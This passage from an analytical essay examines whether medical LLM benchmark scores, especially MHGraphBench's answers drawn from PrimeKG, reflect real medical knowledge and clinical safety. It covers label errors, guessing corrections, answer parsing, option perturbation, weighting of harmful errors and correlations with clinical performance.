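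In fact checking, a program that chose replacement diseases at random would rarely pick such a close relative. For a true statement about schizophrenia, 3 of the other 74 diseases in the graph (about 4%) are explicitly types of schizophrenia. The two-hop questions are much more exposed to this problem because they always ask about a related disease, and PrimeKG takes its disease–disease links largely from Mondo's hierarchy, which connects general diseases with their subtypes. About half of the verification labels are "no", and a missing link is most likely to be an oversight in these cases.

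This may help to explain why some strong models scored no better than chance on two-hop verification. A model that reasoned from each disease to its relative, and answered "yes" every time, would score about 50%. GPT-5-mini scored 50.25% (603 out of 1,200), and three weaker models scored 49.75% (597 out of 1,200). The two totals add up to 1,200, as they would if GPT-5-mini had given the same answer to every question and the weaker models had always given the other. This could also be a coincidence, and we can't tell from the scores which answer GPT-5-mini favoured. Liu and colleagues' evaluation code records how often each model chose "yes", so publishing those counts would settle both questions.

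### Facts that have changed since 2021

In August 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved zuranolone, the first pill specifically for postpartum depression. Postpartum depression is one of MHGraphBench's seed diseases, but the benchmark's data are from June 2021, before the approval. The benchmark therefore probably has no question about zuranolone as a treatment for postpartum depression, so a model that had never encountered the drug would lose no marks.

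A reference graph can also be out of date when an older drug gains a new use. In December 2022, the FDA approved cariprazine, already sold for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, as an add-on treatment for major depressive disorder. A graph from 2021 can contain both the drug and the disease without the new indication. The label for a question about the pair is then probably "none" or "off-label use", and a model with up-to-date knowledge is marked wrong for a correct answer. Such errors penalise newer models more than older ones.

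Chandak and colleagues' own data show how quickly this happens. They looked up 40 therapies that the FDA had approved since June 2021 and found 11 of the drugs in PrimeKG. For 10 of those 11, the graph had no indication link between the drug and the disease it had just been approved to treat. This suited their test of whether the graph could help predict new uses, because the answers were not already in it. But if the graph is used as an answer key, its labels for those 10 drugs are out of date.

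### Good databases disagree

Replacing PrimeKG with a more authoritative source would help with some of these faults, but authoritative sources also differ. The clearest evidence concerns drug interactions, in which one drug changes the effect of another. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) compared three sources that clinicians rely on: the British National Formulary (BNF), the French medicines agency's Thesaurus, and Micromedex, a commercial database widely used in the United States.

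Together the three list 121,351 interacting drug pairs. Only 6,970 pairs, or 5.7%, appear in all three, and 78% appear in just one, partly because the three cover different drugs. When Kontsioti and colleagues kept only the drugs that all three cover, the share of pairs found in all three rose to 15.6%, but more than half still appeared in only one.

If a benchmark used the BNF as its reference, a model that had learned the French list perfectly would recognise only 43% of the BNF's interactions, even among the drugs that both sources cover. The same model would score 100% on a benchmark made from the French list.

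These figures exaggerate the disagreement about serious risks, because interactions that a source rated as critical were more likely to appear in several sources. The data also came from different years, between 2018 and 2019. The figures do not apply directly to indications, which regulators define more formally. Contraindications are probably more like interactions, because a compiler has to decide how serious a warning must be to count as one.

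### What label errors do to a score

A little algebra shows how wrong labels affect a score. Take questions with two possible answers, yes and no. Let $a$ be the probability that the model's answer is medically correct and $e$ the probability that the label is wrong, and assume for now that the two kinds of error are independent. The answer matches the label in two cases. Either both are right, with probability $a(1-e)$, or both are wrong, with probability $(1-a)e$. The expected agreement is therefore

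$$A = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a clinician who makes no mistakes has $a = 1$ and scores 90%. A model that copies every mistake in the source scores 100%, although only 90% of its answers are medically correct. The formula does not cover this model because its errors are not independent of the label errors.

| Wrong labels | Faultless clinician | Model that is right 80% of the time | Model that copies the source |
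|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 74% | 100% |
| 20% | 80% | 68% | 100% |

On questions with four options, two wrong answers can differ, so an imperfect model scores slightly lower than the table shows, while the clinician's score stays the same.

Solving for $a$ gives an estimate of the model's medical accuracy:

$$a = \frac{A - e}{1 - 2e}.$$

The highest-scoring model on MHGraphBench's fact-checking questions got 64.35%. Its true accuracy would be about 68% if 10% of the labels were wrong, and about 74% if 20% were. Independent label errors of a plausible size therefore explain only a small part of the low scores. However, most of these questions concern genes and proteins, and evidence about drug databases is a weak guide to the error rate there.

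### Can noisy labels still rank models?

A benchmark's defender could reply that the models' ranking matters more than their exact scores. If all the models are scored against the same faulty labels, the best one should still come first.

Under the independence assumption, the formula can be written as $A = e + (1-2e)a$, so a model with a higher $a$ also has a higher expected $A$ as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. However, label errors make differences between models harder to detect. With 10% of labels wrong, a ten-point difference in medical accuracy shrinks to an eight-point difference in expected $A$, and detecting it takes roughly one and a half times as many questions.

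Independence is hard to believe, though. Language models learn from drug labels, medical websites and online databases, and so do the people and programs that compile reference graphs. Let $b$ be a model's agreement on the correctly labelled questions and $c$ the share of wrong labels that it repeats. Then

$$A = (1-e)b + ec.$$

If 10% of the labels on a yes/no test are wrong, a less accurate model can score higher than a more accurate one. For example, a model that matches 95% of the correct labels and none of the wrong ones scores 85.5%, while a model that matches 90% of the correct labels and 80% of the wrong ones scores 89%. The first model's medical accuracy is 95.5%, and the second's is 83%.

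By the same formula, if 10% of labels are wrong, differences in how often two models repeat the wrong labels can shift the gap between their scores by at most ten points. GPT-4.1 leads Qwen2.5-32B by 14 points on MHGraphBench's overall average, so label errors at that rate could not reverse their order. But the five GPT models are within two points of one another. If one of them repeated 20 percentage points more of the wrong labels than another, that could account for the whole difference between their scores.

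MedCalc-Bench asks models to calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of returning to hospital, from written case notes. Its developers produced the reference answers by using GPT-4 to extract the relevant details and simple programs to do the arithmetic. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had another language model recalculate each answer five times, with access to web search and a calculator. They accepted a new answer when at least four of the five results agreed, or three if another came very close. By this measure, at least 27% of the 1,047 reference answers in the test set were probably wrong or belonged to questions that could not be answered from the notes. One of the original programs had counted part of a coma score twice.

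Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 questions on which the original and new labels differed sharply. The new labels matched the physicians' answers on 37 questions, and the original labels matched on 10. These questions were deliberately chosen as the most disputed cases, so the result does not mean that 80% of all the original labels were wrong.

Ye and colleagues also graded four leading models against both sets of labels. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the original labels, and 16 to 23 points higher on the new ones. The gains differed between models by about seven points, as did the original scores, so the original ranking is unreliable. The new labels could have their own bias, since all five calculations came from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

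Wrong labels can do further harm when developers use them for training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small open model, one on the original labels and the other on the new ones. Both started at 28% on the 50 questions that physicians had answered. The copy trained on the new labels reached about 52%, and the other about 38%. If a developer trained a model on PrimeKG and then tested it on MHGraphBench, the model could learn the answer key's mistakes and the benchmark would mark them as correct.

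### When experts disagree about the label

So far, the argument has assumed that a careful expert could supply a medically correct answer to every question. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that this holds for some kinds of question but not others. Its benchmark has 500 invented lung-cancer cases, each with a proposed treatment and one of four labels: the evidence supports the treatment, the evidence supports it with reservations, the evidence doesn't support it, or the case lacks the information needed to decide.

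Two oncologists independently labelled 50 of the cases. One agreed with the benchmark on all 50 and the other on 34 (68%). The sample was harder than the benchmark as a whole, because AI systems had disagreed on 30 of the cases.

Of the 16 disagreements, 15 concerned missing information or the choice of the best treatment. The second oncologist accepted 19 of the 20 "unsupported" labels but only 1 of the 10 "insufficient information" labels. In several of the other nine cases, the benchmark required details such as the patient's earlier treatment, but the oncologist considered the genetic evidence sufficient. In three other disagreements, the oncologists differed over whether an approved drug deserved full support when a better one might exist.

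For questions like these, the error rate $e$ has no single value, because it depends on which oncologist's answer counts as correct. A benchmark can still include such questions if it accepts more than one answer or reports how often experts agree. Labels for clearly unsuitable treatments seem much more reliable, at least in this small sample.

An audit of MHGraphBench would be most useful for the contraindication labels, which appear in 3,348 questions, nearly a quarter of the total. Even the best model agreed with the label on only 43.6% of these questions. Either the models know little about contraindications in psychiatry, or psychiatrists would also reject many of the labels. The scores can't show which explanation is right, but a modest audit could. If two psychiatrists independently checked 200 randomly chosen contraindication labels and found 10% of them wrong, the margin of error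 would be about four percentage points either way. The team that read cancer and heart labels needed 5 to 20 minutes for each one. At that pace, the audit would take each psychiatrist 17 to 67 hours.

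## What an accuracy figure hides: guessing, wording and harmful errors

Even if every label in MHGraphBench were correct, the scores would still be hard to interpret, because a model can match a label without having learned the fact, and because harmless and dangerous errors lower the average equally.

### Scores without knowledge

A common correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks blindly from $m$ options. If it knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions, its expected accuracy is

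$$A = k + \frac{1-k}{m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{A - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}.$$

The best score on relation prediction, 58.63% with four options, gives a $k$ of 45%. The best score on fact checking is higher, 64.35%, but with only two options $k$ falls to 29%. (The assumption is crude. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, and the formula treats this partial knowledge as full knowledge of fewer questions.)

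A model that doesn't know the answers can also beat random guessing by always giving the most common answer. MHGraphBench has one question about the type of each of its 1,847 entities, and 1,326 of them are genes or proteins, so a model that always answered "gene or protein" would score 72%. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 70.76%. The size of the graph suggests that at least 790 of the 1,634 labels for relation prediction are "none". If so, always answering "none" would score at least 48%. The last column of the table replaces $1/m$ in the formula with the score for always giving the most common answer.

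| Family | Best score | Blind guessing | Always the commonest answer | Corrected best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity typing | 98.48% | 20% | 72% | 95% |
| Fact checking | 64.35% | 50% | 50% | 29% |
| Two-hop verification | 62.08% | 50% | about 50% | 24% |
| Relation prediction | 58.63% | 25% | at least 48% | at most 20% |

By this measure, results are weakest for relation prediction, the closest of the four families to prescribing. The same comparison is useful on any benchmark. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 15 medical datasets. On one dataset, two versions of Jev, a model that scores a list of candidate answers instead of writing text, got 21% and 28% right. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 53.5%.

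### Three scores near 50.2%

GPT-5-mini got 603 of 1,200 two-hop verification questions right, which could mean that it gave the same answer every time. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each got 602 right, which makes this more likely. Random guessing would average 600 right answers, with a standard deviation of about 17, so three models guessing independently would score within one question of each other only about once in 500 tries. Such close scores would be routine if all three models gave the same answer to nearly every question, because each score would roughly equal the number of questions for which that answer was correct.

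The same three models scored between 60% and 66% when they had to choose the relation in the same two-hop contexts, which is another reason why a lack of knowledge is a poor explanation.

Two statistics help to detect a constant answer. The prediction rate is the share of questions on which a model gives a particular answer, such as "yes". Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on the questions labelled "yes" and its accuracy on those labelled "no":

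$$B = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{right on "yes" labels}}{\text{all "yes" labels}} + \frac{\text{right on "no" labels}}{\text{all "no" labels}}\right).$$

If 80% of the labels are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%. On an evenly split test, balanced accuracy adds almost nothing, because that model and one that guesses at random both score about 50% on either measure. The share of "yes" answers (the prediction rate) distinguishes them, since it is 100% for the first model and about 50% for the second. Liu and colleagues report neither balanced accuracy nor the prediction rate.

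Favouring one answer can also raise a model's score. In the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, many models favoured "yes" or "maybe" on a set of questions where "yes" was over-represented among the correct answers. Newer models did this less and scored lower as a result.

A model may even favour an option's letter rather than its content. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* summarises a study of 20 language models that preferred certain option letters, such as A, whatever the option contained. In MHGraphBench's yes/no questions, A always means "yes", so a preference for A can't be told apart from a tendency to agree. Swapping the letters on half of the questions would distinguish the two.

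### Turning a reply into a letter

To mark the GPT models' answers, Liu and colleagues' program searched each reply for a pattern such as "Answer: (B)". If it found none, it looked for a letter at the start of the reply or elsewhere in the text. This looser search could mistake the first word of "A direct link is unlikely" for option A and record a "yes". Liu and colleagues don't report how many replies needed this fallback or how many contained no usable letter, so parsing errors are another possible cause of the scores near 50.2%.

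For the open models, the program took the option letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, rather than having it write a reply, so every question received a valid answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B still scored 6.55% on entity typing, where blind guessing gives 20%. Bad luck can't produce a score that low over 1,847 questions. The model must have systematically favoured wrong options, so the score doesn't measure whether it can tell a drug from a gene. Part of the cause may be that its developers trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, which this scoring method doesn't allow.

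Accuracy counts a refusal to answer as an error, even when refusing is safer. A careful doctor, for example, would decline to diagnose from a missing scan. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the accompanying image, and removed the image. GPT-4o scored 3.4%, far below the 20% expected from guessing, because it often refused to answer.

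The other leading models in that test answered without the images and scored higher than they should have. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. Its score without images fell to 32.0% when Gu and colleagues shuffled the options, and to 20.0% when they replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. So the original options had been helping the model, perhaps because it had seen the questions in training or because some diagnoses are more common than others. Researchers could run a similar check on a graph-based benchmark by hiding the drug's name in each relation question. If a model then scored higher than it would by always giving the most common answer, the excess would come from something other than knowledge of the drug.

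### Changing the options

Du and colleagues also reordered the answer options in their datasets. Among the 11 models they report in most detail, accuracy moved by less than 1.5 points, but between 4.5% and 16.6% of individual answers changed. Accuracy barely moved because nearly as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A benchmark that runs each question once, in one order, can't detect these changes. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the figures may not hold for models that reason first.

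Larger effects appear when researchers remove the right option. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on US licensing exams, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They argued that a model that works through the medicine should score about the same. All six models lost ground:

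| Model | Original questions | Right option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.7% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.7% | 38.2 |

Accuracy dropped least for the two models built for step-by-step reasoning, but the test had only 68 questions, so the size of each drop is uncertain.

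Newer models have the same problem. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, gave 17 models a similar test, using exam questions and difficult real cases from *JAMA*, a medical journal. On the real cases, when "None of the above" was the right answer, GPT-5.2 chose it only about half the time and GPT-4o about 30% of the time. When the option read "I don't know" instead, GPT-5.2 chose it in about 25% of cases, and when it read "I need assistance", in about 20%. In Du and colleagues' version of the test, 21 of the 23 models lost accuracy.

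These results are weaker evidence of missing knowledge than they first appear. Bedi and colleagues altered 100 questions but kept only the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that "none" had become the right answer. In the other 32, another option was presumably still defensible. Guo and colleagues describe no such check, and their real cases use the question "What would you do next?", to which the second-best option is often a reasonable answer. None of the three studies tested doctors on the altered questions.

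Telling a model what to expect seems to help. The prompts in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) warned that there might be no valid option and penalized invalid choices. At the low end, errors were less frequent than in the *JAMA* cases, but GPT-5, which answered 98.3% of the original questions correctly, still picked an invalid option 11.6% of the time, and other models did so up to 52.2% of the time.

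### Changing the question

In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) took MedQA questions that a model had already answered correctly and had another AI system keep altering them to try to make the model answer incorrectly. On average, the models ended up wrong on 94% of these questions, and o4-mini, the most robust, failed on 69%.

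It would be a mistake to read 94% as an error rate in ordinary use. The attacking system had up to five rounds, saw the model's earlier answers and could combine six kinds of change. Some of these went well beyond rewording, such as inverting the question or adding a physiologically impossible value. Persistence alone raises the total. If each attempt had an independent 43% chance of success, five attempts would succeed 94% of the time:

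$$1 - (1 - 0.43)^5 \approx 0.94.$$

The attacker learned from each attempt, so the real attempts were not independent and 43% is only an illustration. The result does show that a determined attacker can sometimes mislead a model that first answered a MedQA question correctly.

Harmless rewording lowers accuracy much less than deliberate attacks do. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews an earlier study in which most models kept nearly all of their performance after paraphrasing, and another in which minor rewording sometimes changed GPT-4's answers. Real questions probably fall between harmless rewording and deliberate attacks, because patients and doctors add irrelevant details without meaning to mislead.

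*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested seven models on case descriptions with and without distracting material. On the clean descriptions, five models got 39 out of 40 priority decisions right, and the differences among all seven were not statistically significant. With distracting material added, the best and worst models differed 7.8-fold on an index of how well they extracted the relevant information, a gap the clean test did not reveal. The index also rewards brevity, so the gap does not mean that the worst model made 7.8 times as many mistakes.

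### Training on the reference graph

PrimeKG's files are public, so language models may have read them in training. Researchers call it contamination when training material overlaps with a test. There is good evidence that models memorise parts of other public graphs. Ranaldi, Zugarini and colleagues (2025), in *Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks*, asked models for the identifiers that Wikidata, a general knowledge graph, assigns to its entries. The Moon's is Q405, which nobody could work out from its name. On a set of common entries, GPT-4 gave the right identifier for 74% of the more frequent ones and 48% of the less frequent ones. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) found a similar link between frequency and recall for biomedical identifiers.

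No model in Liu and colleagues' test can have memorised PrimeKG in a usable form, because such a model would score close to 100% on relation prediction and none reached 60%. Partial memorisation is harder to exclude. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark built from hospital records, tested for it by giving models half of a radiology report and asking them to continue. It concluded that no test of this kind can exclude exposure that changed a model's behaviour but left no word-for-word recall. Using recent data helps only partly. *SoftGene* (2026) used late-2025 releases of gene databases, but notes that many of the entries are much older than the releases.

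A high score on memorised triples is poor evidence of a model's accuracy on drugs that PrimeKG omits, or on rare drugs that seldom appear in the training text. Anyone using the score as evidence of safety needs it to hold for those drugs too. For a fact the model did memorise, such as that lithium treats bipolar disorder, a doctor has no reason to care whether it came from PrimeKG.

### Which errors the average contains

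Liu and colleagues also report accuracy separately for each relation. The average across the 15 models was 59.1% for indications and 35.8% for contraindications, the lowest of the seven relations. The other five averaged between 51.7% and 56.6%. The table shows five of the models, with their scores on relation prediction for comparison.

| Model | Relation prediction | Indication | Contraindication |
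|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 57.3% | 81.7% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 78.1% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38.4% | 80.4% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.9% | 83.9% | 30.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.7% | 75.3% | 27.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 36.6% | 59.1% | 35.8% |

The figures for each relation are hard to interpret because they pool question families with different chance levels, and it is unclear which families they include. Liu and colleagues list 239 questions on off-label use, but two of the accuracies in that row, 50.5% and 66.0%, cannot come from a whole number of right answers out of 239. All 15 accuracies in the row do fit a total of 103 questions. Several diseases show the same mismatch. Each time, the listed total exceeds the total that fits by a multiple of four, as would be expected if the calculation had left out the four two-hop families.

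If so, the contraindication figure comes almost entirely from fact checking, where guessing scores 50%, and relation prediction, where it scores 25%. Guessing on an even mix of the two would score 37.5%, slightly above the models' average of 35.8%. The figure would also be based on many fewer contraindication questions than the 3,348 listed.

Qwen2.5-7B has the highest indication score of all 15 models, but its overall score on relation prediction is barely better than blind guessing. A tendency to answer "indication" would explain both results. A hypothetical model with no medical knowledge might call every drug in relation prediction "indicated" and get half of the fact-checking questions right. With equal numbers of both question types, it would score 75% on indications and 25% on contraindications, close to Mistral-7B's actual scores of 75.3% and 27.0%.

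This is only an inference, since Liu and colleagues don't publish which wrong answers the models chose. A confusion matrix, which counts how often a model gave each answer for each label, would show whether the models called contraindicated drugs "indicated" or merely "none". That difference can matter more to a patient than several points of accuracy.

### Two models with the same score

On a hypothetical test of 1,000 drug–disease pairs, half of them approved uses and half contraindications, a cautious model and a permissive one each score 90%. The cautious model's 100 errors are all approved uses that it labels "none", while the permissive model's are all contraindicated drugs that it labels "indicated".

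The cautious model causes harm of omission, in which a patient goes without a treatment that would have helped, while the permissive model causes harm of commission, in which a patient receives something dangerous. To compare them, someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind of harm. If a missed approved use does 1 unit of harm on average and a contraindicated drug does 10, the cautious model's errors over the 1,000 test pairs add up to 100 units and the permissive model's to 1,000, even though both models score 90%.

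But the test has equal numbers of each kind of pair, and a clinic won't. Each model is wrong on 20% of the pairs of one kind. If a share $q$ of the questions in real use involve a contraindicated drug, the expected harm per 1,000 questions is

$$H_{\text{cautious}} = 1000\,(1-q) \times 0.2 \times 1, \qquad H_{\text{permissive}} = 1000\,q \times 0.2 \times 10.$$

| Share of questions about a contraindicated drug | Harm, cautious model | Harm, permissive model |
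|---|---|---|
| 2% | 196 | 40 |
| 5% | 190 | 100 |
| 9.1% | 182 | 182 |
| 20% | 160 | 400 |
| 50% (as in the test) | 100 | 1,000 |

The two models are equally harmful when $q$ is 1/11, or about 9%. Below that, the permissive model is safer, although it looked ten times worse on the test. With a weight of 100 for contraindicated drugs, this value would drop to about 1%.

MHGraphBench's reference graph has more than twice as many contraindications as indications because its sources recorded more of them. That ratio doesn't show how often each comes up in practice. Doctors usually ask about drugs that seem suitable, so contraindicated drugs may be much rarer in their questions than in the graph. They could be more common in an app that patients consult about medicines they already have at home.

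A single weight for each kind of error is also too simple. Missing the only drug that works for someone with severe depression can be worse than recommending one with a mild contraindication. Some benchmarks, such as NOHARM, weight errors by severity, which requires clinicians to judge the cases. The weights are still judgements, but anyone who disagrees with published weights can change them and recalculate. An unweighted average is also a choice of weights, because it counts every error equally, which few clinicians would choose to do.

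### When a test finds no errors

Suppose now that a model answers 1,200 questions about drugs without a single dangerous mistake. Its true rate of dangerous mistakes could still be above zero, because rare errors may not turn up in a sample of that size. If the true rate is $p$ and the questions are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in $n$ questions is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

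$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model makes no dangerous errors on 1,200 test questions, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its true rate of such errors at about 0.25%, or 1 in 400. A model with that error rate would make about 25 dangerous mistakes a day in a service answering 10,000 similar questions daily, yet it would have about a 1 in 20 chance of making none on the test.

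Drug safety researchers use the same rule. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the result would give 95% confidence that the true rate was below 1 in 417. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events detected" does not establish that a treatment is harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied.

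For a benchmark, $n$ should include only questions that could reveal the error being measured. A question about a gene, for example, can't reveal whether a model would recommend a contraindicated drug. If only 100 of the 1,200 questions involve contraindications, the limit for missed contraindications is 3%.

The 3/n limit also assumes that the questions are independent, and those in MHGraphBench are not. The same drugs and diseases recur throughout, so a model that answers one question about bipolar disorder correctly is likely to answer related ones correctly too. As a result, 1,200 of these questions provide less evidence than 1,200 independent ones, and the true limit is higher than 3/n. Repeating the questions in another order or wording could also expose errors that the first run missed, as Du and colleagues' reordering suggests.

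The hardest condition to meet is that the test questions resemble real use. The limit of 1 in 400 applies only to the kind of question the test sampled. If each test question names one drug and one disease, but doctors ask about a pregnant patient who already takes three other drugs, even a perfect score sets no limit on the error rate for the doctors' questions.

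## Whether knowledge scores predict clinical decisions

Whether a patient should take a drug depends on more than whether the drug treats their disease. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) gives an example adapted from a real consultation. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction five days after an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. She has recovered, her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. Her doctor asks whether she can.

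The triple "nivolumab, indication, melanoma" is correct, but it doesn't answer the doctor's question because it leaves out details the answer depends on.

| What the decision depends on | In this case |
|---|---|
| The patient's history | She reacted severely to this same drug |
| Dose | A slower infusion or very gradual dosing might be possible |
| Timing | The next infusion is two weeks away |
| Missing information | Blood tests could show whether the drug is still harming her |
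| Competing risks | Another reaction could kill her, and so could the cancer |
| When to act and when to refer | Someone has to cancel or confirm the next dose, and an allergist may need to see her first |

GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting the patient's oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving preventive drugs and then going ahead with a slower infusion, which Wu and colleagues present as the weaker answer. Both models would almost certainly answer correctly if asked whether nivolumab treats melanoma, so that question would not have revealed this difference.

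Doctors also make decisions in stages, ordering a test, seeing the result and thinking again. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out that knowledge benchmarks often cover only a single moment. The fourth step in the argument from score to safety holds only if a model that knows the facts also uses them well in such cases. Several groups have tested whether models do.

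### Testing the same models on facts and on patients

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current models on three kinds of question, all of which physicians wrote using Chinese-language materials. The simplest were 319 multiple-choice questions about what a guideline recommends. Another 852 described a patient, stated the clinical question and supplied the information needed to answer it. The remaining 365 presented a complete laboratory report with little context, and the model had to identify the problem itself.

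Physicians divided the ideal answer to each question into points. A model's score is the share of available points it earned, and an answer containing a safety-critical error earned no points.

| Type of question | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline facts | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Patient described, question stated | 29.2% | 65.8% |
| Laboratory report, problem not stated | 18.2% | 44.7% |

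The drop partly reflects how the questions were asked and scored, not only how much harder decisions are than facts. The guideline questions were multiple choice, while the others required written answers, and Zhao and colleagues found that longer answers earned more points. On the laboratory reports, the models earned 77% of the points for picking out the relevant information but only 16.5% of those for matching it to evidence. To earn the evidence points, a model had to name a supporting source, which a competent doctor might not bother to do.

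The 16% score for recommendations is harder to discount. The models mostly left out advice that the physicians wanted. They seldom made the dangerous errors on the physicians' list, avoiding 95.5% of the possible penalty points.

Could a hospital have used the guideline scores to pick the model that does best on patients? To compare two rankings of the same $n$ models, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation,

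$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Between guideline facts and laboratory reports it was −0.40, which taken literally means that models with better recall made worse decisions. Zhao and colleagues rightly give this figure no weight. The best and worst models differed by only seven guideline questions out of 319, so their order is mostly luck.

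### Matching exam questions to hospital records

Older models left more room for comparison because their exam scores varied more. Alaa and colleagues took licensing-exam questions from MedQA and used the correct answer to match each one to ten patients in the records of a large academic hospital. If the answer was a drug, for example, they looked for notes in which a doctor had listed that drug in the patient's assessment and plan. They then tested whether models that answered a question correctly also gave the correct answer for the matched patients.

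Their main measure, $\alpha$, is a model's accuracy on the patients matched to MedQA questions that the model answered correctly. They found that $\alpha$ was not much higher than the model's accuracy on all the patients, and concluded that a right answer on MedQA does not strongly predict a right decision in the hospital.

That comparison understates the connection, because the accuracy on all patients already includes those behind the right answers. A fairer comparison is with $\beta$, the accuracy on patients matched to questions that the model got wrong. Alaa and colleagues don't report it, but their other figures imply it. If $m$ is the model's MedQA accuracy and $h$ its accuracy on all the matched patients, then

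$$h = \alpha m + \beta(1-m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta = \frac{h - \alpha m}{1-m}.$$

| Model | MedQA ($m$) | All patients ($h$) | After a right answer ($\alpha$) | After a wrong answer ($\beta$, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
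| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

The last column is rough because it comes from rounded figures and assumes that $h$ covers the same patients as $\alpha$. Four of the seven models were more than twice as accurate after a right answer as after a wrong one. Knowing the fact seems to help, although part of the difference may arise because some drugs and diagnoses are easier than others in both settings. But even after a right answer, every model except Llama 3 got more than half of the patients wrong.

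Ranking the models by MedQA score works much worse. Alaa and colleagues describe a modest correlation between the two sets of scores, but the rank correlation calculated from their table is about zero. GPT-4 came second on MedQA and second to last on the patient cases, partly because it often gave no answer when shown the hospital notes. Leaving GPT-4 out raises the correlation only to about 0.1. With so few models, though, this comparison could easily miss a substantial true correlation.

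The hospital side of the comparison is also weak because "accuracy" means agreement with what one doctor wrote, and two patients who receive the same drug may have little else in common. MedQA has more questions about diagnosis than about treatment, and its case descriptions omit most of the irrelevant detail found in real notes.

### What a correlation of 0.59 means

A larger study points to a stronger relationship. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 published studies of clinical performance and compared them with the models' scores on standard benchmarks. MedQA had the highest rank correlation with clinical performance, at 0.59. The average correlation between pairs of medical benchmarks was 0.79.

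Another statistic from the same study, Kendall's $\tau$, is easier to interpret. Ignoring ties, $(1+\tau)/2$ is the chance that, of two models picked at random, the one with the higher benchmark score also does better clinically. For MedQA, $\tau$ was 0.52, which gives 76%, compared with 50% by chance.

But much of what Kim and Yoon count as clinical performance is performance on other exam questions. Two thirds of the 702 results came from multiple-choice tests, and doctors rated the answers in only one third. MedQA predicted results on board-exam questions best. It did worse on case descriptions and patients' common questions, and was notably weak at predicting how well a model communicates with patients or manages their care overall. The estimate is also noisy. Kim and Yoon had results for only 3.6 models per clinical task on average, and they used statistical estimates to fill in the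 medical benchmark scores that were missing, about 42% of the total.

MedQA scores correlated only slightly more strongly with clinical performance than scores on non-medical tests did. The correlation was 0.54 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.52 for HumanEval, a programming test. Neither test measures medical knowledge. Larger and newer models probably do better at nearly everything, so any reasonably hard test ranks them roughly in order of clinical performance.

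Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found evidence for this outside medicine. When researchers use statistical methods from psychology to estimate an underlying ability from many benchmark scores, the result often reflects little more than the model's size. A correlation across 85 models of very different sizes may therefore be weaker among models of similar size, such as two that a hospital is choosing between.

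*Comparing averages from different tests*

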